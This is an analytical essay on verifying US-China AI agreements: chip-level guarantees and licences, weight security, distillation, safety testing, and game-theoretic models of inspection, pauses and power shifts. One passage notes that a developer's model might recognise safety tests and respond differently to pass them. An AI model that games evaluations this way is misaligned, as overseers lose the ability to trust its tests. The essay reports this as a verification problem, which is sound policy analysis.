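The cost depends mainly on whether engineers can add these devices to existing chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has 20.2 million frontier chips, so replacing all of them could cost several times as much. Taps and sensors could avoid that expense, but precise measurements might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

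### Chips that report and chips that refuse

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a feature in or attached to a chip that lets its owner prove how the chip has been used or restricts what the chip can do. In *Part III* of a series on flexible versions, called flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe an extra processor that monitors the AI chip and produces reports on its behaviour that others can check. A protective enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

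Some of these chips would only report on their use, by signing a record after each job of the code and data used. A missing or suspicious record would alert the inspectors, but by then a forbidden run might have finished, and governments would still have to decide how to respond.

Other chips would block forbidden jobs. One design would slow the chip down unless it regularly received a new digital licence. This combines verification with enforcement, so the injured side would not have to discover a breach and then organise a response. It would also give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down another country's computers. China has already seen Washington halt sales of the H20, and it is unlikely to accept chips that need continuing approval from a US agency. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences while the rival watches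 but has no veto.

Either kind of chip is useful only if both sides trust it. Hardware security has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor for the same device, and the device would lock unless the processors' outputs matched. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors.

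Inspectors would also have to look for compromised devices coming out of the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand at random. If a state had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 100, it would be less than 10 per cent. Random testing is therefore much better at exposing preparations for a large secret cluster than at preventing the theft of a model, for which a single compromised device may be enough.

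### Weights and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model. A state might promise to keep them in one secure data centre, or not to pass them to an ally. Inspectors could check the building's security and monitor the data leaving it, which Scher and Thiergart consider a promising way to keep track of every copy of a model in use. But they cannot prove that nobody copied the weights before inspections began, because copying, unlike stealing a chip, leaves nothing missing.

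A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which it may be able to collect through ordinary customer accounts. If the United States and China promised to stop their companies from distilling each other's models, the company whose model was copied would hold much of the evidence. It could see how many questions each account had sent and whether the pattern looked more like data collection than normal use. But it wouldn't know how the answers were used afterwards, and the account may not be in the real user's name.

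Similarities between the two models would not prove distillation, because AI-written text is now all over the internet and a developer can train on it unintentionally. Stronger proof would require access to the suspect's training data. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. That is a serious gap for a ban on distillation, since a model can learn a lot from a small set of well-chosen answers.

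Even a company with good evidence may not want to publish it, because the next copier could learn how to avoid detection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, mention the same dilemma for states that disclose evidence of cheating on arms agreements. Evidence against a company also doesn't prove that its government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that failing to report one would count against them. This works better for a large training run, which officials can reasonably be expected to notice, than for a company's use of foreign customer accounts.

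### Research, safety tests and human control

Research on better algorithms leaves even less to inspect, because a breakthrough may be a short piece of code or an idea in someone's head. Inspectors could look for large experiments, interview researchers or track where they work, as two of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would do. They would still miss small experiments and private conversations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on such research and warns that publishing these methods could help people evade them.

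A rival can only partly check promises about safety. If a company releases a model to the public, a foreign government can run its own tests without asking. But Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and change how the model responds. Testing the public model also wouldn't reveal how the developer trained it or what other models it uses in private.

Checking pre-release tests, which Bessent expected the November dialogue to discuss, requires more cooperation. Scher and Thiergart identify several difficulties: confirming that the tested model is the one the company will use, protecting both sides' secrets, and choosing tests that measure the danger. Confidential computing, which runs approved code in a sealed part of a chip, could help with the first two. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic, a US AI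 company. But the science of testing is immature, so even a verified pass would not establish that a rival's model was safe.

Human control of weapons is probably the hardest promise to check. A rival can read an army's published rules, watch its exercises and listen to its officers, but it can't see what happens between a computer's recommendation and an order to fire. The army could show its records of human approval, but it writes those records itself. It could let inspectors examine the software, but an operator might change a setting after they left. The software may also run on only a few chips aboard a ship or vehicle, far from any data centre that inspectors know about.

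### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

A state that intends to keep its promise may still have good reason to block inspectors, even though blocking them makes it look guilty. Coe and Vaynman explain why in a model with two states, A and B. B can secretly build a new weapon, and A can respond by building weapons of its own or attacking. Both would be better off with an agreement in which B stays unarmed and A offers B better terms in their dispute.

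If B allows no inspections, A has to rely on its own intelligence. A deal can still work if B expects to lose more by getting caught than it could gain by cheating. Let δ be the value today of a payoff one period from now, λ the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a period, *k* its cost and τ the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *S* be what the two sides save together by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* the amount by which B would be better off armed than punished. B will comply if

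δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is what B can expect to lose if A withdraws the deal's rewards, and the right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating.

As an example that meets these conditions, suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole dispute worth 10 over time. Conflict would leave A with 5 and B with 4, so a deal avoids a loss of 1. Arming reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success each period, and B can expect 8 once armed. B's expected gain from cheating is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.62. The expected punishment exceeds this gain only if A has at least a 61 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

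If A's intelligence is not good enough, B can let inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn where B's other weapons are or how to attack the site, which would make conflict more attractive to A. B could respond by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal survives only if A's potential gain from exploiting the information plus B's potential gain from walking out is no greater than the value of the deal. This is the security requirement, and it sets a maximum level of openness.

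Suppose that each 10-percentage-point increase in A's chance of detecting cheating shifts 0.04 of the value of conflict from B to A. Both requirements in the example are then met when that chance is between about 68 and 78 per cent. If each increase shifts 0.06 instead, A needs at least a 72 per cent chance, but the deal is safe only up to 52 per cent. So no level of inspection works, even though both states would prefer a deal to conflict.

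Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however quickly that state could arm. This result is striking for AI, where a sudden advance is one of the main fears. But their model leaves out false alarms, and an inspector reading a data centre's power use could easily mistake a permitted job for a forbidden one. The model also treats the cost of inspection as negligible, which would not be true if states had to replace millions of chips.

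Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince Washington that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but much of what it was protecting was the regime's own security.

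### When civil and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. They look at how easily an outsider can distinguish civilian from military use, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread.

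Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear plants are usually separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States have therefore been able to accept intrusive inspections.

Drones and cyber weapons have both problems and fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. In their study of 24 technologies, almost every attempt to limit a technology while it was in this zone failed. They expect military AI to fall into it too, because its purpose is hidden in software and because so many civilian and military systems will depend on it.

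This forecast goes beyond their evidence. They deliberately left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, as much of military AI does. Their argument also concerns AI software more than the equipment it runs on. Large clusters of advanced chips are expensive and consume a lot of power, and the chips come from a few factories, so an agreement about them has better prospects than one about algorithms. But chips are less isolated from the rest of the economy than nuclear plants are, because the same chips can serve a hospital, a laboratory or an army.

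Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could limit what others do with such a technology instead of who may have it. A ban on certain cyberattacks, for example, would not require inspecting a rival's models, but a breach would become visible only after the damage was done.

### One data centre, three uses

A single data centre might answer questions for paying customers, train new models and analyse satellite pictures for the army. A rival state cannot tell by looking at the chips whether the centre is conducting a forbidden training run, because they look the same whatever they are doing and the operator can move them between tasks with a software command. Inspectors therefore need information about the work itself.

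The information inspectors would need is mixed up with customers' data, the company's most valuable algorithms and military intelligence. Even a power meter could reveal a coming military operation if the army's use of the chips rose sharply beforehand. An operator could therefore have good reasons to turn inspectors away even if it were keeping every promise about training.

A state could protect its military secrets by putting the army's chips in a separate hall closed to inspectors, but its rival would then have to treat that hall like a hidden data centre. A hall with 10,000 H100s could pass a limit of 10²⁵ calculations in about a month.

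*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its technical body use different methods at sites sensitive for national security. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. An army is unlikely to accept this rule for a system it uses every day.

A cap on the size of the closed hall might be easier to accept. Inspectors could count the chips entering the hall and restrict its connections to other computers without learning what the army does there. A hall with 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁵ operations. That delay would give the rival time to notice other signs of a violation, but the cap would do nothing to enforce a promise about how the army used AI in war.

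### Could private inspection remove the trade-off?

Inspectors can sometimes check a fact about a secret without seeing the secret itself. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting state supplies and guards a small group of computers, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room where they are kept. The inspected state's models and data go in, and little more than a pass or fail comes out. If this worked perfectly, a rival could learn that a training run had stayed below the limit without learning anything about the model.

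In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such methods reduce how much the balance of power shifts as detection improves. In the example above, lowering the shift per 10 points of detection from 0.06 to 0.04 was enough to make a deal possible, so private inspection can be useful even if it is imperfect.

The equipment probably cannot remove the trade-off entirely, because it is itself a risk. A sensor or security processor inside a rival's data centre could contain a hidden function for spying or sabotage, and Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. Shared designs and random testing would reduce this danger, but they take time to develop, and a government that suspected a flaw would have to decide whether to keep the equipment running in a crisis.

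Some facts that inspectors need are themselves sensitive. A rival with a full list of a country's data centres would know how much compute the country has and where to aim in a war. Baker and colleagues argue that this need not prevent an agreement, because the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk.

Private inspection is least helpful with undeclared sites, since a sealed computer can check only the work that someone gives it. To look for hidden chips, a rival would still need factory records, informants, satellites and perhaps the right to visit a suspicious building at short notice. A state that was hiding nothing about AI might still refuse such a visit to protect other secrets in the building.

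## What is a promise worth if nobody can check it?

A state can still make concessions in return for a promise it cannot check, but they should be worth less than the promise would be if the rival were certain to keep it. When both sides promise the same restraint, each has to consider how likely it is to catch a breach in time and how much it would give up to improve that chance.

### Paying for an invisible promise

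Suppose one state issues chip licences to a rival in return for a promise to keep AI out of a secret weapons programme. The promise is worth 10 to the licensing state if the rival keeps it and nothing if the rival breaks it. The licensing state loses 4 by issuing the licences. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability *p*, the promise is worth 10*p*, so it should agree only if *p* is at least 40 per cent. At 30 per cent the promise is worth 3 and the deal fails, even if the rival would have kept its word.

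The 40 per cent figure assumes that a broken promise does no further harm. It could do harm if the buyer relied on it, for example by putting off defences it would otherwise have built. If that harm comes to 2 on top of the licences, 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) has to be at least 4, and the buyer needs at least a 50 per cent chance of compliance.

The figure also assumes that the seller would certainly have gone ahead with the programme without a deal. If there was already a 20 per cent chance that it would drop the programme for its own reasons, the buyer gains only the increase above 20 per cent, and *p* has to reach 60 per cent. For this reason, the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons may have been worth little to either side.

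### Why the offer attracts cheats

Suppose the licences are worth 5 to the seller, and keeping its promise would reduce that gain by 3. An honest seller gains 2 from the deal and a cheat gains 5. Both would accept, so the buyer cannot tell from acceptance which one it is facing.

The buyer could protect itself by offering fewer licences, but honest sellers would refuse a smaller offer before cheats did. Assume that the value of the licences to the seller falls in proportion to their cost to the buyer. If the buyer puts the chance of compliance at 30 per cent, it can offer licences that cost it up to 3. These are worth 3.75 to the seller, so an honest one gains 0.75 after paying 3 to comply. At 20 per cent, the buyer can offer licences that cost it no more than 2. These are worth 2.5 to the seller, so an honest one would lose 0.5 by complying, while a cheat would still accept. The buyer should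 therefore expect anyone who accepts to be a cheat, and no deal is possible. With these numbers, that happens whenever the buyer's estimate is below 24 per cent.

The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). He imagined cars whose quality was spread evenly between 0 and 2, with each car worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. Buyers cannot see the quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars they value at 1 or less. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers would pay only 0.75 for one. At any other price, buyers would also pay less than the price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

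Akerlof counted these lost trades as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheats take from their victims. In the chip example, a deal that the seller kept would leave both sides better off, the buyer by 6 and the seller by 2. An honest seller therefore loses when it is mistaken for a cheat, and has its own reason to want inspection if it can protect its secrets.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect, because Washington is not choosing among hundreds of anonymous governments. But a single government can choose which promises to offer. If it intends to cheat, it will prefer to promise restraint where nobody can check, and to ask in return for something it can measure.

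### Estimating the chance of compliance

Officials have to estimate the 40 per cent themselves because no inspection can supply it. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP 2026) argues that authoritarian states hostile to the West typically violate arms control limits that become inconvenient. Anyone who accepts this should put little value on a Chinese promise that would require a large sacrifice to keep. The objection is weaker for promises that require little of China, but the state receiving them should not concede much in return for those either.

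Other officials could look at the same record and reach a higher figure, and better technology would not remove that disagreement. *The politics of verification*, published during the Cold War by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argued that whether verification is adequate and how far the parties can trust each other are political or subjective judgements, and that groups with different interests will make them very differently.

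When a breach is hard to see, experience reveals little about whether a promise is being kept. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is keeping a promise. If the rival were breaking it, the state would have a 10 per cent chance of noticing over several years. If the state notices nothing in that time, it should raise its estimate only to about 43 per cent, because it would probably have noticed nothing either way.

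Even a sound judgement about today's leader may be out of date before the promise ends, because a state's decision-makers can be replaced or change their aims. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the type shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A state that is 90 per cent sure the present leader will keep a promise, and 70 per cent sure of each of the next two, should put the chance that all three will keep it at 44 per cent. China has to make the same calculation about American presidents.

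### When both sides promise to pause

In a mutual pause, each state holds back in exchange for the other doing the same. In the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines when two rivals would agree to such a pause and keep to it. The paper is partly a test of Plan A, a published proposal for the United States and China to halt frontier development for several years.

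The model uses the same four outcomes as the simple games earlier. Pausing means stopping research that makes AI more capable while continuing safety research. Each state values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally unless one breaks out. Active development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In a catastrophe, both states lose the value of survival and control but still bear these costs.

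| Payoff | What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | I advance secretly and my rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C | Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R | Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S | I pause while my rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These values make the game a prisoners' dilemma, so without detection both states advance and get 1.0 each instead of 2.5.

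Detection changes this if it comes early enough for the other state to restart its own programme. Let *q* be the chance of that. A state that breaks out then gets R with probability *q* and T otherwise, so it does at least as well by complying when

C ≥ *q*R + (1 − *q*)T, which means *q* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Gan's values this is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

The threshold is low because a state loses more from a failed breakout than it gains from a successful one. Success raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while failure lowers it to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. At the threshold, a 32 per cent chance of losing 1.5 cancels out a 68 per cent chance of gaining 0.7, so the state gains nothing on average from trying.

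At this threshold, cheating brings no expected gain, but a state that tries it anyway will still succeed 68 per cent of the time, leaving the victim with 0.6 instead of 2.5. This deterrence gives little protection against a leader who enjoys a gamble or overestimates what a breakout would gain. If the rival valued a successful breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, the required chance of detection would rise to 50 per cent.

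The injured state must also be willing to respond. In Gan's example it would restart, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait only 0.6. If it thought a race was so dangerous that waiting was better, even perfect detection would not deter cheating, because the cheat would know that no response was coming.

### What monitoring costs

Gan turns this chance of detection into an amount of monitoring. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitors would find evidence of a breakout while one was under way. Let *w* be the response window, the number of months in which the other state can still restart and recover its position. If findings come at random, the chance of finding nothing during the window is e^(−*mw*). For compliance to pay, this must be no more than (C − R)/(T − R). Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

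*m* ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / *w*.

The numerator is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the two states will buy. If each unit of *m* costs a state η, it is left with C − η*m* after paying. It will agree only if that is at least as good as racing, which gives the upper bound:

*m* ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither state will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month.

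With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires a detection rate of 0.383/12, or about 0.0319 per month. At that rate, monitoring would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, but it would have the required 32 per cent chance of doing so within 12. It would reduce each state's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 each would get from a race.

With a window of 5.74 months, monitoring of 0.0667 would be enough to deter cheating, but it would cost each state 1.80. That is more than the 1.5 each gains from cooperating. Each would be left with only 0.70, so both would rather race. The pause can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, the point at which the necessary monitoring costs as much as each state gains from cooperating.

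A government might want more protection than deterrence alone provides. To limit a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent, it would need ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, findings a month, even with the longer window. That is more than three times the most that either state would pay for. At that maximum, a breakout at the start of the pause would still have about a 51 per cent chance of success.

### Why growing compute shortens the window

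In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind a leader. If the leader halts and the follower secretly continues, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. This is why the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

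The pause freezes both countries' models but not their stocks of chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that breaks out after a year of honest compliance therefore starts with the same model it had on the first day but can do research twice as fast. It catches up in 8.61 months. This is more than half the time it would have needed at the start of the pause, because extra chips do not speed up diffusion.

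| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the pause can no longer hold, even though neither side has cheated. Comparing only the two countries' best models would not reveal this change, because the gap between them stays at six months throughout.

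### How long could a pause last?

The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change. In each case below, Gan considers a pause planned to last 36 months.

| Case | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The injured state needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
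| Both do the same safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower relies half as much on diffusion and more on its own research | 2.5 |
| The follower has equal compute and is still six months behind | Never |
| Equal compute and models; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal compute and models; a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

At twice the base cost, neither state will pay for more than 0.0278 findings a month, but deterrence needs 0.0319 even on the first day, so the pause never starts. At half the cost, the pause still holds at month 31.8 because its scheduled end is by then so close that a breakout could not succeed before the leader restarted.

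Rivals that are more alike have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, working without diffusion, closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. If the two start level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, and the pause can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. In Gan's model a clear gap helps because the follower must close it before a breakout puts it ahead, which contradicts the common idea that equals find arms control easier.

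Gan also calculates the minimum lead needed for a pause to start if the follower gains nothing through diffusion. It is 11.6 months if the two have equal compute, 7.3 if the follower has half as much, and 4.9 if it has a quarter. Segal estimates that in May 2025 China had about a fifth of the US share of computing power. Under these assumptions, a pause could at least begin if the American lead is anywhere near the year that Trump claimed. But diffusion from American laboratories or growth in China's share of compute would shorten the window.

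If Washington granted chip licences in exchange for a Chinese pause, it would give up some of the time it needed to respond to a breach. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Selling it more advanced chips would tend to shorten that time.

### How far to trust these numbers

Gan writes that the values for survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and they are not estimates of what Washington or Beijing wants. The monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption. A reader can take seriously whether a lower monitoring cost or faster chip growth moves the date earlier or later without treating month 18.9 as a forecast.

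The date depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. The payoffs in the example assume a 40 per cent risk in a race, but the scenario on which Gan bases the technical side implies 80 per cent. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to stay paused, so monitoring could not deter anyone from breaking out. The threat to respond becomes believable only once safety research has reduced the danger, so the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the pause is worth less to both states and can hold only until month 0.1.

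It is also unclear whether the breakout in the model would gain the follower anything. If the follower advances secretly from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI models. But the leader restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. The follower therefore has a reason to break out only if it can use a temporary lead for something valuable, such as gaining a military advantage.

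The game covers one review period, so states cannot renegotiate, renew the pause or punish a cheat later. Gan notes that repeated dealings might make agreement easier. Other assumptions favor the pause. The leader's own opportunity to break out stays fixed at 12 months in the base case. If it shrinks as compute grows, the pause can fail at month 12.4 instead. Even when monitoring is sufficient, both states may race if each expects the other to.

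Every finding in the model is true and public, which no real system could guarantee. Suppose that false alarms came once every 100 months on average and that any alarm led to a race. A 36-month pause would then have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and complying would be worth 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.0, or 2.05, before monitoring costs. A breakout would be more tempting, and each state would have less to gain from paying for monitoring. The model also counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring. It leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which are the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's account.

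For this working paper, Gan used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all of the output. The two monitoring bounds take only a few lines, so anyone can check them by hand. Independent replication would matter more for the catch-up times, which depend on a simulation.

### When the shift in power is in plain sight

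Better monitoring would help in Gan's model, because the pause fails when a breach becomes too hard to catch in time. But a deal can also fail when neither side is hiding anything. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) assumes that both states know everything about each other's strength and aims, and asks why they might still fight.

As in the earlier example of a commitment problem, the prize is 1 a year and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before, so the prize is worth 10 in all. Suppose that war would destroy a tenth of it and give the rest to the winner, and that state A would win with a probability of 0.3 today but 0.7 from next year. State B would therefore win a war today with a probability of 0.7, which makes fighting now worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 to B.

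To keep B from attacking, A has to offer at least 6.3. A can hand over this year's entire prize, worth 1. From next year, however, A could get 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left A with less than that. A can therefore credibly promise B at most 10 − 6.3 = 3.7 from next year, which is worth 3.33 today. B attacks because A's best believable offer, 1 + 3.33 = 4.33, is less than 6.3.

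Powell states the general rule in terms of what each side could secure by fighting. Let M₁ be that amount for the rising state and M₂ for the declining one, let δ be the weight on next year, and let V be the value of the whole stream. A deal must break down when

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what A and B save by not fighting. In the example the shift is 5.67 − 2.7 = 2.97 and the surplus is 10 − 9 = 1. If A's chance of winning rose only from 0.3 to 0.4, the shift would be 0.54, and A could offer B enough to prevent a war.

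This rule covers three situations that look different. In a preventive war, a rival is growing stronger. In a pre-emptive war, whoever strikes first has an advantage, so a state that stops to negotiate hands that advantage to its rival. In the third, the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, as Czechoslovakia was in 1938. If states care about the future almost as much as the present and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, a deal breaks down in all three situations once the shift in the chance of winning exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, this threshold is about 11 percentage points.

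The same formula suggests that full-scale war is an unlikely response to a rival's lead in AI. If war destroyed half of what the two states were fighting over, the shift in power would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible, and a nuclear war could destroy much more. Sabotaging a data centre or abandoning a pause would do less damage, so a smaller shift could make either worthwhile. AI could also shift power quickly. Aarne and Petrie point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that an early lead could help a state build even better systems and gain an advantage in other technologies.

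Chip sales are also concessions that can shift power. Building on a model by Fearon, Powell shows that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance only slightly, because the states can keep adjusting the terms as power shifts. The danger comes from a concession that causes a large jump in power, such as a mountain pass that controls an invasion route. By this reasoning, a steady flow of older chips is easier to bargain over than one sale that lets the buyer build something decisive. But nobody knows in advance how much computing power would produce such a jump.

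More information may not rescue a deal like this, and Powell gives a case in which it made war more likely. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he took the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became steadily more certain of his aims, and more certain that they could not accommodate them. Inspectors in a rival's data centres could likewise find that the rival had kept every promise so far but would soon be strong enough not to need the deal.

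Patell and Guest apply this to the fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely on everything that matters. They doubt that such an advantage is technically certain, but a rival that fears it might act anyway. An American promise not to use the advantage against other countries would be hard to believe, because even an aggressive government could show restraint for years and then break its word once it had the advantage. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that powerful.

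Patell and Guest argue that Washington only has to make waiting look safer than attacking, so a rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that the advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy another state. And if the rival expects to catch up within a few years, the promise only has to hold until then.

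## When can an unchecked promise still hold?

Gan's pause and Powell's bargain both break down when a state would gain by breaking its promise. A promise that nobody can check is more likely to hold if something removes that gain, or if breaking it would endanger something else the state values.

### Restraint out of self-interest

The easiest promise to accept is one that the rival would want to keep anyway, as in an assurance game, where each state only needs enough confidence in the other. Let *b* be the probability that a state puts on its rival's restraint. Restraining is worth *b*C + (1 − *b*)S to it, and racing is worth *b*T + (1 − *b*)R. It therefore restrains when

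*b* ≥ (R − S)/[(R − S) + (C − T)].

Here R − S is what a state loses by holding back alone, and C − T is what it gains by joining its rival in restraint instead of racing ahead. Gan's values are C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6 and T = 3.2. If T is lowered to 2.0, so that a state would rather share restraint than win alone, the threshold is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent.

*The Manhattan Trap* explains why a state might rank winning alone below mutual restraint. It shares the assumption behind calls for a race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But a system that could overpower every army would threaten even the winning state if that state lost control of it. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of rival systems, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the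 few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

The paper concludes that a state needs little confidence that its rival will show restraint, so verification could be far from perfect. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. The text implies 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone, although the printed table reverses these two. With the text's values, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks the chance of its rival also restraining is above 1/(1 + 8), or about 11 per cent.

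That low figure depends on valuing lone restraint at 0, but the paper also assumes that being at an adversary's mercy is as bad as human extinction. If restraining alone were worth −9, a state would need to be 10/(10 + 8), or 56 per cent, sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A state that expects AI to confer a decisive advantage has more reason to fear a race, but it also has more to lose by trusting a rival that cheats. The argument doesn't apply to people who expect AI to bring gradual gains.

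Roussel and colleagues work out how great the fear has to be. Let *H* be the harm of a catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. Let *W* be the share of the prize that the loser misses, and σ the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. If two states are level and racing carries the model's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, each prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

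*H* ≥ 0.5(*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1.

Each prefers to pause even if its rival races when

*H* ≥ 0.5(0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

Between the two values, the states are in an assurance game.

| Case | Both race if *H* is below | Both pause if *H* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
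| Loser keeps 30 per cent, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A clear lead changes when each state will pause. If one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, and the other values are those in the first row, the leader will pause once *H* passes about 1, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard won't join a pause until *H* reaches 3.7, partly because a "pause" in this model is a temporary halt for safety, after which one state still wins, probably the leader. A pause that froze the competition or shared the benefits might appeal more to Beijing.

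The 15 per cent risk is the weakest assumption. If a leader thinks racing gives the same speed at a risk of only 1 per cent, the value of *H* needed for a mutual pause between level states rises from 1.6 to about 38. People might also accept very different levels of risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk.

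A race can start if even one leader does not fear winning it. If Washington values a lone lead at 3.2 and Beijing values it at 2.0, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing expects this and races too, because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from holding back. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *H* and leave differing beliefs to later work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he does not fear winning. It also finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the two states may differ in their fear of winning, or at least in their caution.

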